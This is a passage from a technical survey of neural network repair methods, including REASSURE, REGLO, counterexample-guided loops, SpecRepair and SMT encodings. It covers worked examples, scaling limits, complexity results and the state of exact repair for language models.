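Suppose inputs to the example network run from 0 to 3. The fault at x = 2 lies in the region from 1.1 to 3, where the output is 1.1, so the patch subtracts 0.6. With γ = 10, the patch fades out between 1.1 and 1, and the output at x = 1 remains 1. With γ = 5, it would fade out more slowly and lower the output at x = 1 to 0.7, which would violate the second requirement. Fu and Li prove that γ can always be made large enough that the patch causes no violations in neighbouring regions that meet the specification.

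The patched output is continuous, unlike the decoupled one, and it never differs from the original by more than 0.6. No repair can have a smaller maximum change, because the output at x = 2 has to fall from 1.1 to 0.5. The exact weight repair changes the output at x = 3 by 1.

A region in a high-dimensional space can have exponentially many corners. Fu and Li use linear programming duality to find p without listing them. A linear function never exceeds a limit on a polytope if the polytope's inequalities, scaled by non-negative multipliers and added together, imply that limit. On the region from 1.1 to 3, for example, multiplying x ≤ 3 by 0.2 proves that 0.2x never exceeds 0.6. The solver finds the multipliers and the coefficients of p at the same time, and the program stays linear because the numbers in the region's inequalities are already known. A later section describes a method that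 combines duality with bound propagation.

On a simplified aircraft network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty linear regions in 2.5 seconds. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%, whereas the decoupled method reduced it to 85.6%. The largest network was a modified AlexNet with about 60 million parameters. Fu and Li attached the patch close to the output to keep the program small. Repairing the network on 50 images lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while the decoupled method lowered it to 68.9%. A patch near the output is local in the hidden layer's values, but not necessarily in the input images.

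On handwritten digits, the repair seems to correct little beyond the listed images. When Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified images, accuracy rose from 98% to 99%. The images came from the test set itself, which has 10,000 images, so they account for the whole increase. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern when they repaired 100 foggy digits on networks of different sizes. They included a lookup table that simply stores the listed images with their correct answers:

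| Network | Method | Accuracy lost on clean digits (points) | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits (points) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 neurons wide | APRNN | 1.3 | 31.5 | 5 |
| | decoupled | 2.1 | 23.3 | 187 |
| | REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| | lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 |
| 9 layers, 200 neurons wide | APRNN | 1.4 | 24.7 | 372 |
| | decoupled | 3.9 | 6.6 | 15 |
| | REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 15,356 |
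| | lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 |

Unlike a lookup table, which covers only single points, a patch covers a whole linear region, but the regions here were evidently too small to contain other foggy digits. Patches also make the network larger. For the smaller network in the table, each repaired region adds 164,851 parameters to the original 89,610. When Tao and colleagues patched 500 regions of another digit classifier, it grew from 150,210 to 318 million parameters and took a minute to classify one image.

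They also dispute that REASSURE is sound. They report that if two listed inputs lie in the same linear region but have conflicting requirements, the tool returns an incorrect network instead of signalling failure. Two neighbouring regions with different requirements can also cause an error on their shared boundary. Fu and Li's definition of region repair has a single convex set of permitted outputs, so these cases may fall outside their proof. But a list of misclassified images normally involves several labels, so a user should check the patched network on every listed input.

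### Requirements on pairs of inputs

The methods so far restrict the output at one input at a time. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues) repairs networks for global robustness, which requires that a small change to any input in a region change the output by at most ε. Fairness is a special case in which only a protected attribute changes.

The search for violations uses the network's slope. If the output changes by more than ε when the input moves a distance d, the slope must exceed ε/d somewhere along the way, so the search only needs to examine linear regions steeper than this. Not all of these regions violate the requirement, because a steep region may be too narrow for the output to change much. The slope depends on which neurons are on, so finding the steepest region is a mixed-integer program. The method therefore uses binary variables to find faults but not to repair them. On larger networks,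 random sampling replaces this search.

A verifier then bounds how far apart the last hidden layer's values can be for two nearby inputs, and the repair is the smallest change to the output weights that keeps the difference in output within ε. If the objective is the sum of absolute changes or the largest change, duality turns this into a linear program, as in REASSURE.

A repair in one region can make another too steep. Suppose the output of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1.1) may change by at most 0.08 when x moves by 0.2, so the slope must stay between −0.4 and 0.4. Between 0 and 1.1 the slope is 1, and lowering the first unit's output weight from 1 to 0.4 brings it within the limit. But this changes the slope above 1.1 from 0 to −0.6, so a second round has to change the other output weight from −1 to −0.8. REGLO therefore repeats the search and keeps the earlier regions in the linear program.

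For ReLU networks, Fu and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a network that meets the requirement everywhere in the chosen region if the search for steep regions is exhaustive. They also prove that each round has a solution, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds because setting all the output weights to zero gives a constant output, which is always robust.

In the reported experiments, REGLO met the requirement on three security classifiers with 7 to 25 inputs, taking 3 seconds, 3.5 minutes and 8.7 minutes. The repaired networks were slightly more accurate than those from VGRP, a method that builds verification into training. VGRP needed more than two hours on two tasks and did not finish the third in a day.

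The other experiments repaired only 30 sampled regions, and the results fall short of a proof. On a credit-scoring network, a change in age was supposed to move the output by at most 0.01. The repair lowered the verified limit on the output change from 12.5 to 0.29 and reduced accuracy by one percentage point. An attack that searched for violating pairs still found a difference of 0.028, above the target, although the same table gives the share of violating pairs as 0.0%.

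The target was 0.5 for a traffic-sign classifier, the largest model in the study. The repair brought the verified limits down from more than 230 to between 2.3 and 7.6, and the attack found no difference above 0.2. The repaired classifier may well meet the target, but the verifier could not prove it. Accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 7.2 points, depending on the class of sign. Fu and colleagues expect larger networks to be harder still, because both the verifier and the search for steep regions slow down as networks grow.

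## Alternating between a repair step and a verifier

Some of the linear methods above repair a region by listing every corner of it or of its linear pieces, which can be far too many inputs. Counterexample-guided repair adds an input to the list only when the network has failed on it:

1. Repair the network for the inputs on the list.
2. Ask a verifier for an input anywhere in the region where the repaired network breaks the specification.
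3. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the list and return to step 1.

Majd and colleagues used such a loop around the repair samples of the prosthesis controller, and Goldberger and colleagues used one on an aircraft network. The repair step can use an exact solver or gradient descent, because the guarantee comes from the verifier's final proof. Wurm describes both kinds of repair step as common in repair tools.

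### One round by hand

The smallest repair in the worked example gave the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1.4x − 1.3), which outputs 0.9 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 2. Suppose the specification also requires y ≤ 0.92 for every x from 0.9 to 1. The output is 0.9 at both ends of this interval, which meets the requirement. But the second unit stays off until x = 13/14, so the output equals x up to that point, where it peaks at about 0.929 before falling. Every x between 0.92 and 0.95 violates the requirement, and a verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 13/14.

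The repairer adds this input to the list and solves again, with only the second unit's weight w and bias b free. There are now three conditions:

- 2w + b ≥ 1.5, so that y ≤ 0.5 at x = 2;
- w + b ≤ 0.1, so that y ≥ 0.9 at x = 1;
- (13/14)w + b ≥ 0.0086, so that y ≤ 0.92 at x = 13/14.

The conditions at x = 1 and x = 2 together require w to be at least 1.4. Those at x = 1 and x = 13/14 require w/14 to be at most 0.0914, so w can be at most 1.28. Repairing only the second unit therefore cannot satisfy all three conditions.

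The first unit's incoming weight u belongs to the same layer, so the repairer can change it too while keeping the constraints linear. Setting u = 0.92, w = 1.32 and b = −1.3 gives y = ReLU(0.92x) − ReLU(1.32x − 1.3). The outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 are still 0.9 and 0.5. Between x = 0.9 and x = 1, the output peaks at about 0.906, where the second unit switches on, so the verifier finds no violation.

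This repair's total change from the original network is 0.08 + 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.6, the same as for the repair that failed on the interval. Meeting the region requirement meant changing a third parameter.

### What each outcome proves

Boetius and colleagues write region repair as a single optimisation problem, which minimises J(θ) while requiring the satisfaction score to be at least 0 for every input x in the region. Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and J measures the loss in performance or the size of the change. This is a robust optimisation problem, meaning that its constraints must hold for every value of some quantity, in this case the input. Each repair step solves a relaxed version that keeps only the constraints for the listed inputs.

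The loop can find a minimal repair. Because the relaxed problem has fewer constraints, its smallest repair is never larger than the smallest repair for the whole region. If the verifier finds no violation, that repair is also the smallest for the region. In the example, any change to u, w and b that meets the conditions at x = 1 and x = 2 has total size at least 0.6, so the final repair is minimal among changes to these three parameters.

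The loop can also stop if an exact solver proves that no repair works on all the listed inputs, since then no repair that changes the same weights can work on the whole region. If time runs out first, the latest repair is only known to work on the listed inputs.

### Whether the loop ends

Boetius and colleagues asked when the loop is certain to stop after a finite number of rounds. Their answer depends on the model, the set of inputs and the verifier:

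| Model | Set of inputs | Verifier returns | Certain to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear in the input | closed polytope | worst violation | yes |
| single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | box | worst violation, at a corner if several tie | yes |
| neural network | bounded | worst violation | open in 2023 |
| neural network | unbounded | worst violation | no |
| any, even linear | any | any violation | no |

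A linear function takes its lowest value over a polytope at a corner. Once a corner is on the list, the repaired model satisfies the requirement there, so the verifier can't return the same corner again. A polytope has finitely many corners, so the loop must stop. The argument also works for a single neuron on a box, because increasing any one input moves the neuron's output in only one direction.

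In a larger network, the worst violation may lie inside the region, as it did at 13/14, and it may move whenever the weights change.

For unbounded sets, the proof constructs a case in which the loop never terminates. In a simplified version, a network with one parameter θ has the outputs ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), and their sum must be at least 1 for every real x. θ = −1 meets this requirement, but the objective is to keep ReLU(−θ) small, so the repair step chooses positive values instead. Starting from θ = 0, the verifier can return x = 0 and the repair step θ = 1, then x = 1 and θ = 2, and so on.

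If the verifier stops at the first violation it finds, the alternation may never reach a valid repair, even for a linear model on a bounded interval. Suppose θ − x must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and the repair should keep θ as close to 0 as possible. The answer is θ = 1, and a verifier that returns the worst violation finds x = 1 immediately. But a verifier that returns the first violation it finds might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to cover the latest input, so θ never gets past 1/2.

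The loop can also run forever on the worked example, even though the region is bounded and the verifier returns the worst violation. With u, w and b free, every repair of total size 0.6 has the form u = 1 − s, w = 1.4 − s and b = −1.3, for some s between 0 and 0.1. Suppose the solver always returns the smallest s that the list allows. With 13/14 on the list, s is 0.0092, and the worst violation moves to x = 0.935, where the output is 0.926. Adding this input raises s to 0.0158 and moves the worst violation to x = 0.939. The violation shrinks by about 29% each round but never disappears, because s approaches the required 0.0316 without reaching it. If the solver had returned s = 0.1, the loop would have stopped at once.

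This shows that a margin is useful in practice. If the repair step requires an output of at most 0.919 at the listed inputs from this interval, the seventh repair satisfies y ≤ 0.92 on the whole interval. Boetius and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 in most of their experiments. The case in the table where all the network's parameters are free remains open.

### Gradient descent as the repair step

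*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact solver with penalised retraining. The satisfaction score for a set of conditions is the lowest of their individual scores if all must hold, and the highest if any one is enough, so either-or requirements need no binary variables.

A global optimiser searches the region for the input with the lowest score. It treats the network as a black box and is fast, but can miss violations. The repair step then resumes training on the original data, with an added penalty for each counterexample. The penalty is the size of the violation times a weight μ, which starts at 1 for each counterexample and doubles if training hasn't removed the violation.

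With this penalty, the loss in the small example from the prosthesis section becomes (y − 1.1)² + μ·max(0, y − 0.5). With μ = 1, the minimum is at y = 0.6, which still breaks the limit of 0.5. With μ = 2, the minimum is at exactly y = 0.5, which meets the limit. In a real network, training may get stuck before it reaches the minimum.

When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, the verifier ERAN checks the whole region. If ERAN finds a violation, the loop continues. The method typically needs only one such check, which is its most computationally intensive step.

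Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared the tool with three others on 36 repair problems from the ACAS Xu aircraft system, with a limit of three hours each. Because the training data was not available, they measured accuracy as agreement with the original network's advisories on sampled inputs.

| Method | Problems repaired | Median accuracy | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 |
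| nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network | 29 | 87.6% | 10 |
| DL2, which adds logical constraints to training | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 |
| Goldberger and colleagues' exact method | 0 | – | 10,832 |

One SpecRepair run did much worse than the median. The repaired network provably met its safety requirement but gave the same advisory as the original on only 14.5% of the sampled inputs. Its scores had changed by only 0.15 on average, about as much as in the other repairs, so the competing advisories probably had almost equal scores before the repair.

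The image experiments required a classifier to keep the correct label when every pixel of a chosen image could change by up to 0.03. On a digit classifier, the tool succeeded in all 100 cases, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. On a classifier of small colour photographs, it succeeded in 88 of 100 cases, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6%. Repair alone is unlikely to raise accuracy by 11 points. The extra training probably improved a network that had not finished learning, so these figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost through repair.

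When penalised retraining fails, a repair may still exist. Boetius and colleagues tested how often it misses one, using simple linear models that predict a record's position in a sorted database. Each requirement needs checking at only two inputs, so an exact repair can be found by solving a quadratic program without integer variables. When predictions were allowed to be off by up to 100 positions, the quadratic program repaired 72% of the models, which means the other 28% could not be repaired. SpecRepair repaired 58%. With a limit of 150 positions, the rates were 97% and 94%. The experiment allowed SpecRepair only two rounds per model, so more rounds might have narrowed the gap.

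### Worst violations, first violations and quick searches

In theory, the worst violation is the better counterexample, but most available verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of counterexample, using SpecRepair's retraining as the repair step. The verifier, ERAN, passes a mixed-integer program to Gurobi, which can either run until it has proven which violation is worst or stop at the first one it finds. For the aircraft networks, ERAN also splits the region into smaller boxes.

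The digit problems each required robustness around 25 images. The aircraft problems covered 34 networks that broke the same safety rule. Combining the paper's success rates with the values on the slides by Boetius and colleagues gives this comparison:

| Share of problems | Digit classifier | Aircraft networks |
|---|---|---|
| Faster with the first violation | 86% | 97% |
| Faster with the worst violation | 6% | 0% |
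| Fewer rounds with the first violation | 20% | 18% |
| Fewer rounds with the worst violation | 56% | 79% |
| Repaired within three hours, first violation | 100% | 100% |
| Repaired within three hours, worst violation | 96% | 82% |

Finding the worst violation usually saved rounds, but the extra search time outweighed the saving. The advantage in rounds may be larger than the table shows. Using the first violation took fewer rounds on 18% of the aircraft problems, or six networks, and the search for the worst violation also timed out on six. If these are the same six networks, using the worst violation never took more rounds on these problems when both versions finished.

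The failed runs ended because time ran out or because retraining could not remove the listed counterexamples, and none showed signs of an endless loop. The sequences of counterexamples that would keep the loop running forever in theory are contrived, and a real verifier seems unlikely to produce them.

A falsifier searches for violations faster than a verifier but can't prove that there are none. One such method runs gradient descent on the input from ten random starting points. On the digit classifier, it was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. Boetius and colleagues called the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more. This combination was fastest in 70% of cases, and the verifier alone in 26%.

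The same falsifier generally found no violations in the aircraft networks. SpecRepair's global optimiser found them, again about ten times faster than the verifier, but the whole repair sped up by less. The repair sometimes needed more rounds, and the final proof sometimes took longer, than when the verifier supplied all the counterexamples. Comparing search methods therefore requires timing the whole loop, not only the search. The choice of search made little difference to the repaired networks' median accuracy.

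In 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* still used these loops as baselines for ReachECO. The loops fine-tuned each controller on its failures and on safe examples of its original behaviour until a verifier certified it. ReachECO was faster and changed the controllers' behaviour less, though its own developers made the comparison. The paper also tried Fu and Li's patches in one loop. They changed behaviour even less than ReachECO did, but the verifier did not support the patched architecture and so could not certify the result. A loop whose repair step alters the architecture may therefore end without a proof.

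### Solving for the whole region at once

Cohen and Stricman avoid the loop by writing the whole region into the formula they give their SMT solver. For the worked example, the formula is:

∃ u, w, b ∀ x: (0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1) ⇒ ReLU(ux) − ReLU(wx + b) ≤ 0.92

The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there exist" and "for all". All other parameters keep their trained values and enter the formula as constants. Each ReLU becomes an if-then-else expression. The solver, Z3, finds values for the free parameters, proves that none exist, or runs out of time.

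Nothing in this formula keeps the rest of the network's behaviour intact. Cohen and Stricman therefore add soft constraints, which ask the repaired network to keep particular decisions, and require that at least a chosen number of them hold. They tried three kinds on their 22-parameter network. The table gives the results for one faulty region with a single parameter free:

| Kind | What one soft constraint covers | Number of constraints | Best accuracy | Total solver time (seconds) |
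|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | one training point | 450 | 86.9% | 32 |
| Grid | one rectangular cell of the input space | 100 | 86.0% | 6,397 |
| Voronoi | all the inputs closest to one sampled point | 153 | 86.0% | 13,994 |

A grid or Voronoi constraint applies to a whole area, so it adds another "for all" condition to the formula. The solver never found a repair within the ten-minute limit per attempt when it had to satisfy more than one such constraint. These two heuristics therefore did almost nothing to preserve behaviour, and their accuracy is weak evidence for or against the idea.

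The constraints on training points took little enough computation to use in large numbers. When the solver could change two parameters and only one of 1,562 points had to keep its label, it found repairs for 156 of the 231 possible parameter pairs, with an average accuracy of 66%. When 1,500 points had to keep their labels, it found repairs for only 18 pairs, with an average accuracy of 97%. The best accuracy hardly changed, from 99.2% to 99.3%, because the search tried enough pairs to find a good one even with the looser requirement. A stricter requirement would help more when there are too many combinations to try.

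That was already the case for the largest network Cohen and Stricman repaired, which had 20 hidden neurons and 162 parameters. It has 13,041 pairs of parameters, so they first repaired each of two faulty regions with one parameter free. At the loosest threshold, the solver took more than five hours on one region and more than six on the other. They then combined the five best parameters for each region into 45 pairs, 33 of which could repair both regions together. The most accurate repair had 99.6% accuracy, down from 100% before the repair.

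They also ran a gradient-based loop on the same problems. After each failed check, the loop retrained all the parameters with 200 new points from the faulty regions and 200 from the original data, for up to 20 rounds. It took at most a few tens of seconds per problem, whereas the searches with Z3 could take tens of thousands of seconds. On all six problems, the best repair from Z3 was 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the loop's. However, each Z3 repair was the best of dozens or hundreds of attempts, while the loop ran once per problem without tuning.

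## How large a network exact repair can handle

Exact repair of a hidden layer has worked on networks with tens to a few hundred neurons per layer and lists of 100 to 1,000 inputs. The main limit is the number of binary variables, which grows with the size of the network and the length of the list.

### Counting the binary variables

For each listed input, point repair needs one binary variable for every hidden neuron in the free layer or after it, unless the bounds L and U settle that neuron's state. The total is therefore

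(listed inputs × hidden neurons in the free layer and after it) − (neuron states settled by bounds) + (variables for either-or requirements).

For 100 inputs and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, this gives:

| Free layer | Hidden neurons encoded per input | Binary variables before bounds settle any |
|---|---|---|
| first hidden | 192 | 19,200 |
| second hidden | 128 | 12,800 |
| third hidden | 64 | 6,400 |
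| output | 0 | 0 |

An either-or requirement with two alternatives at each input adds 100 variables to any row, including the last. In the fairness method of Ma and colleagues, which frees only the final layer, these are the only integer variables, so their number does not depend on network size. Capping the number of weights that may change adds one binary variable per free weight. With five outputs, the output layer has 325 weights and biases, so the cap would add 325 binary variables even if only that layer were repaired.

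The bounds settle more neuron states when the weights can move less. If each weight and bias can change by at most r, a neuron's sum can change by at most r × (1 + the sum of the absolute incoming values). With 64 incoming values of 1, the sum can move by up to 6.5 when r is 0.1 and by up to 0.65 when r is 0.01. A neuron in the free layer whose original sum is 2 therefore needs a binary variable in the first case but not in the second.

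### Why the search slows down

The number of binary variables is only a rough guide to solving time. The repairs of the prosthesis controller all had up to about 4,800 binary variables, but Gurobi took more than four times as long on the repair for the forbidden combination as on the one for the rate limit.

Loose bounds are one cause of slow solving. When a neuron's sum is 0, its true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows any output up to −LU/(U − L), which is half of U if L = −U. In the network above, suppose the free first layer has sums between −6.5 and 6.5, and half the weights in each later layer are 0.1 and half are −0.1. With zero biases, interval arithmetic gives bounds of ±20.8 in the second layer and ±66.6 in the third. The relaxation can therefore give a third-layer neuron an output of 33 when its true output is 0. With so much slack, the relaxation can meet almost any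 specification with hardly any weight change, which keeps the solver's lower bound on that change near zero.

Similar inputs also make the solver repeat work. The prosthesis sensors took 100 readings a second, so neighbouring samples are nearly the same and most neurons have the same state at both. The program still has a separate binary variable for each neuron at each sample. After the solver fixes a neuron's state at one sample, the relaxation may leave its state at the next sample fractional, and the solver has to branch again.

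Even in a small case, almost all of these combinations are impossible. Given 100 different incoming values, a neuron with one incoming weight w and a bias b is on either for all values above some threshold or for all values below it, so at most 200 on/off patterns can occur. The 100 binary variables allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If w is sure to stay positive, the repairer can require that a neuron that is on at one value is also on at every larger value, which removes impossible combinations without removing any repair. With many incoming weights, far more patterns are possible and such rules are harder to find.

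Symmetry makes the solver examine the same repair more than once. Suppose the free layer contains ten neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights, and a repair needs any five of them to be on at some input. There are 252 equally good ways to choose the five. Requiring the neurons to be in a fixed order leaves one repair from each set of equivalent repairs and keeps the minimal repair.

Symmetry should be a smaller problem in repair than in training from scratch, because the later weights are fixed and the objective measures how far each neuron moves from its own original weights. But some objectives can cause a similar problem. If the repairer minimises only the largest single change, every other weight can change by up to that amount without affecting the objective, which leaves many equally good solutions.

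### What helps, and what it costs

Some ways of speeding up the search keep the guarantees, while others weaken them:

| Change | Are all listed inputs guaranteed? | Is the repair provably minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| tighter bounds that are still valid | yes | yes |
| warm start | yes | yes |
| shorter list of inputs | only those kept, until the others pass a check | yes, if the others pass |
| fewer free neurons | yes | only among changes to those neurons |
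| stopping early with a feasible repair | yes | no, but the solver reports a gap |
| relaxing some ReLUs | only after a check | yes, if the check passes |

Computing tighter bounds takes time of its own, so it pays off only if the search becomes shorter by more than that.

Shortening the list of inputs saves more variables than any other single decision. Keeping 20 of the 100 inputs cuts the variables for the third hidden layer from 6,400 to 1,280. The repairer can start with the inputs that the network gets wrong, then check the rest with the counterexample-guided loop, adding back any input that fails. Here the loop must end, because the list is finite.

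This saving depends on the objective. If the objective measures only the weight changes, inputs that are not on the list need no variables. Majd and colleagues also minimise the training error, so every sample in the error term needs its own copy of the ReLUs, even if the network already handles that sample correctly.

A warm start gives the solver a known repair to start from. In the worked example, the linear program with a fixed on/off pattern finds a repair of size 0.9, so the solver can discard every branch whose lower bound is 0.9 or more. Fine-tuning can also supply the starting point if it changes only the free weights and keeps them within their limits. A warm start helps little when the hard part is raising the lower bound.

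If the solver stops early with a best repair of size 0.6 and a lower bound of 0.45, that repair is at most a third larger than the minimum.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a verification method that encodes ReLUs exactly only where a linear relaxation is inconclusive. The paper outlines experiments but reports no measurements. In verification, a relaxation covers every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones, so a proof that the relaxation is safe also holds for the network.

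In repair, the same relaxation can reliably show only that no repair exists, which follows if the relaxed program has no solution. If it has one, its optimum is never larger than the true minimum, but the weights it returns may not repair the network. In the worked example, the unrepaired network satisfied the relaxed program and so counted as a repair of size 0. The repairer therefore has to run the returned network on the listed inputs and restore the exact encoding wherever the network fails.

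### Sizes reached in practice

The prosthesis experiments date from 2022 but remain a useful measure of exact hidden-layer repair. Majd and colleagues stopped the largest one after ten hours. It used a network with 256 neurons per layer and a list of 1,000 samples. Repairing that network's last hidden layer requires up to 256,000 binary variables, about 53 times as many as in the repairs that took minutes.

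*Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence from a related problem, in which the network is fixed and the solver optimizes its inputs. The task was to adjust the measured properties of water samples so that a classifier would label as many samples as possible as drinkable. As in repair, the big-M encoding needs a copy of the network for every sample. With 64 layers of 512 neurons and 500 samples, the problem grew from 500 variables to 5.9 million, with 7.8 million constraints, and the open-source solver SCIP reached its two-hour time limit.

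For a network with six layers of 128 neurons, the encoding took at least 900 seconds on 500 samples. In a separate test with 100 samples, larger networks ran out of memory or exceeded a 300-second limit. A commercial solver might do better, but repair is also hard because all the copies of the network share the unknown weights, so the solver cannot treat them separately.

Zeng and colleagues' own method keeps the network out of the integer program. It alternates between an integer solver for the discrete choices and gradient descent through the network, and penalises disagreement between the two. It took 8.7 seconds in the case where big-M needed at least 900, and its solutions were about as good in their tests. However, their convergence proof assumes that the network's contribution to the objective is convex, which is rarely true of a trained network, so unlike branch-and-bound, the method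 can't guarantee an optimal solution. A repair method built this way would also need a final check on every listed input.

### What complexity theory says about the limit

Complexity theory classifies problems by how hard their worst cases are. A problem is in P if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. With one free hidden layer, deciding whether a point repair below a given size exists is in NP. The proof is the on/off pattern at each listed input. Once that pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

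For region repair, Wurm studies whether changing at most k weights can make the output acceptable for every input in a polytope. His answer depends on which values the weights may take.

If the weights must lie on a finite grid, the repair problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of questions of the form "is there a short answer that holds up against every short challenge?" Here the answer is the list of new weights, and a challenge is a possible counterexample. Checking proposed weights is ordinary verification, which is in co-NP, the class in which every "no" answer has a short proof. Even with a perfect verifier, a solver would still have to search for the right weights.

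If the weights can be any real numbers, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ. This class contains questions that reduce to a statement of the form "there exist real numbers such that, for all real numbers, certain polynomial inequalities hold". A proof can no longer list the weights, because they may have no finite decimal form. For example, suppose the network y = q·ReLU(p·x) must output 2 at x = 1 and its two weights must stay equal. The only repair is p = q = √2. No repair exists on a grid of hundredths, since 1.41² is 1.9881 and 1.42² is 2.0164. A network can therefore have a repair with real weights but none on the grid, so a repaired network needs a separate check after its weights are rounded.

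Both results are only upper bounds, because no one has proved Wurm's conjecture that region repair is complete for these classes, meaning as hard as any problem in them. When k is 0, no weight may change, so region repair amounts to checking whether the original network already meets the specification. Region repair is therefore at least as hard as verification, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

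Wurm proves that a problem about faulty hardware is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem is to decide whether weights that may each drift within a small range can drive a network's output into an unsafe set. His proof fixes the network's input at a single value, so the result also covers point repair for one input with several layers free to change, once "unsafe" is replaced by "required".

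This holds even without ReLUs and when each weight can move only slightly. If only one layer could change, a linear program would be enough to repair the same network, so the difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights together. No integer linear program of polynomial size can express the general problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional networks. It is an open question whether the result holds when each weight appears only once.

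| Repair problem | Class | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| listed inputs, output layer free, no either-or requirements | P | linear program |
| listed inputs, one layer free, on/off pattern fixed | P | linear program, but may miss repairs |
| listed inputs, one hidden layer free | NP | the on/off patterns are a short proof |
| listed inputs, several layers free, real weights | ∃ℝ | complete if weights can be shared |
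| region, weights on a finite grid | Σ₂ᵖ | completeness conjectured |
| region, real weights | ∃∀ℝ | completeness conjectured |

The rows in P assume that the objective is linear and that there is no cap on the number of changed weights. Linear programming has been used on much larger networks than integer programming, up to VGG19 with 143.7 million parameters, because it solves easier problems. The complexity classes describe worst cases, so they don't rule out fast solutions for particular networks. A problem in P can still be too large for the available memory.

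### Language models

As of October 2026, no exact repair of a language model seems to have been published. Two standard operations in the Transformer architecture don't fit into linear constraints: softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions, and layer normalisation, which divides values by a measure of their spread. *WARP* repairs Transformers near the output, but it uses a linear approximation, so its solution isn't exact.

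The closest exact work checks a change chosen beforehand. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) remove one skill from a small Transformer and prove that another survives. In their exact experiment, a greedy search picked an attention head and three neurons to switch off, and the SMT solver Z3 then proved the result. The proof covers every sequence of six tokens (the units of text a model reads), even with small numerical disturbances to the model's internal representation of each token. To make this possible, they replaced the standard operations with piecewise-linear ones. The model represents each token as a list of only 8 numbers.

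They also measured where exact proofs stop, by asking Z3 to prove that the unedited model had the first skill. Each query had a limit of 300 seconds:

| Width | Attention heads | Tokens | Without disturbance | With a disturbance of up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | timeout |
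| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | timeout |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | timeout | timeout |

The inconclusive results come from a relaxation that replaces the choice of tokens with weighted mixtures of them. An encoding with a true/false variable for each choice timed out at every size. The five-minute limit is short, and a different solver might do better. But runs on the largest model in the table also failed to finish within 30 minutes at two other disturbance levels, and that model is tiny compared with any language model in use.

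Bound propagation handled a standard Transformer with two layers, a width of 64 and four heads. It proved that the chosen edit removed the skill for disturbances of up to 0.0091. An attack first disproved this at 0.03, so the true limit lies between the two values. The proof covers disturbances much smaller than a change of wording, since replacing a single token moves the internal representation about 324 times as far.

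A language model's last layer is usually linear, so changing only that layer would again give a linear program. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, requiring a particular next token after one listed text takes 49,999 comparisons, one for each of the other tokens. The repair would guarantee the next token only after the listed texts, but the changed weights would also affect the scores after every other text.

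Uddin and colleagues also point to an obstacle that applies to networks of any size. A harmful capability usually has no definition that a program can check, so neither a verifier nor a repair method has a specification to work with. The skills they study, by contrast, have exact definitions, such as whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks.

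## Finding the suspect neurons first, then solving for their weights

Letting only a few neurons change makes the integer program for an exact repair much smaller. In the layer being repaired, a neuron whose weights stay fixed has a known output at every listed input, so it needs no binary variables. In the earlier example, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and 100 listed inputs, freeing ten neurons of the last hidden layer instead of all 64 cuts the binary variables from 6,400 to 1,000. Freeing ten neurons of the first hidden layer instead cuts them only from 19,200 to 13,800, because all the neurons in the later layers still need binary variables.

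The hard part is choosing the ten neurons. When Majd and colleagues picked ten at random, some of their choices made repair impossible. Fault localisation instead ranks neurons or weights by how strongly they are associated with the network's errors, and a solver then corrects only the top few.

### Scoring neurons from passing and failing tests

The technique comes from software debugging. A tool runs a program on many test cases and records which statements each test executes. A statement that runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones probably contains the bug. In a neural network, neurons take the place of statements, and the repairer has to define when a neuron counts as active, for example when its ReLU output is positive.

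Tarantula, a widely used score, divides the share of failing tests in which a neuron is active by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests in which it is active. If neuron A is active in 8 of 10 failing tests and 9 of 90 passing tests, its score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. If neuron B is active in 2 of the failing tests and none of the passing ones, its score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0) = 1.

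Tarantula therefore ranks B first, although B was inactive in eight of the ten failures. Another common score, DStar, squares the number of failing tests in which the neuron is active. It then divides by the number of failing tests in which the neuron is inactive plus the number of passing tests in which it is active. A scores 64/11 ≈ 5.8 and B scores 4/8 = 0.5, so DStar ranks A above B.

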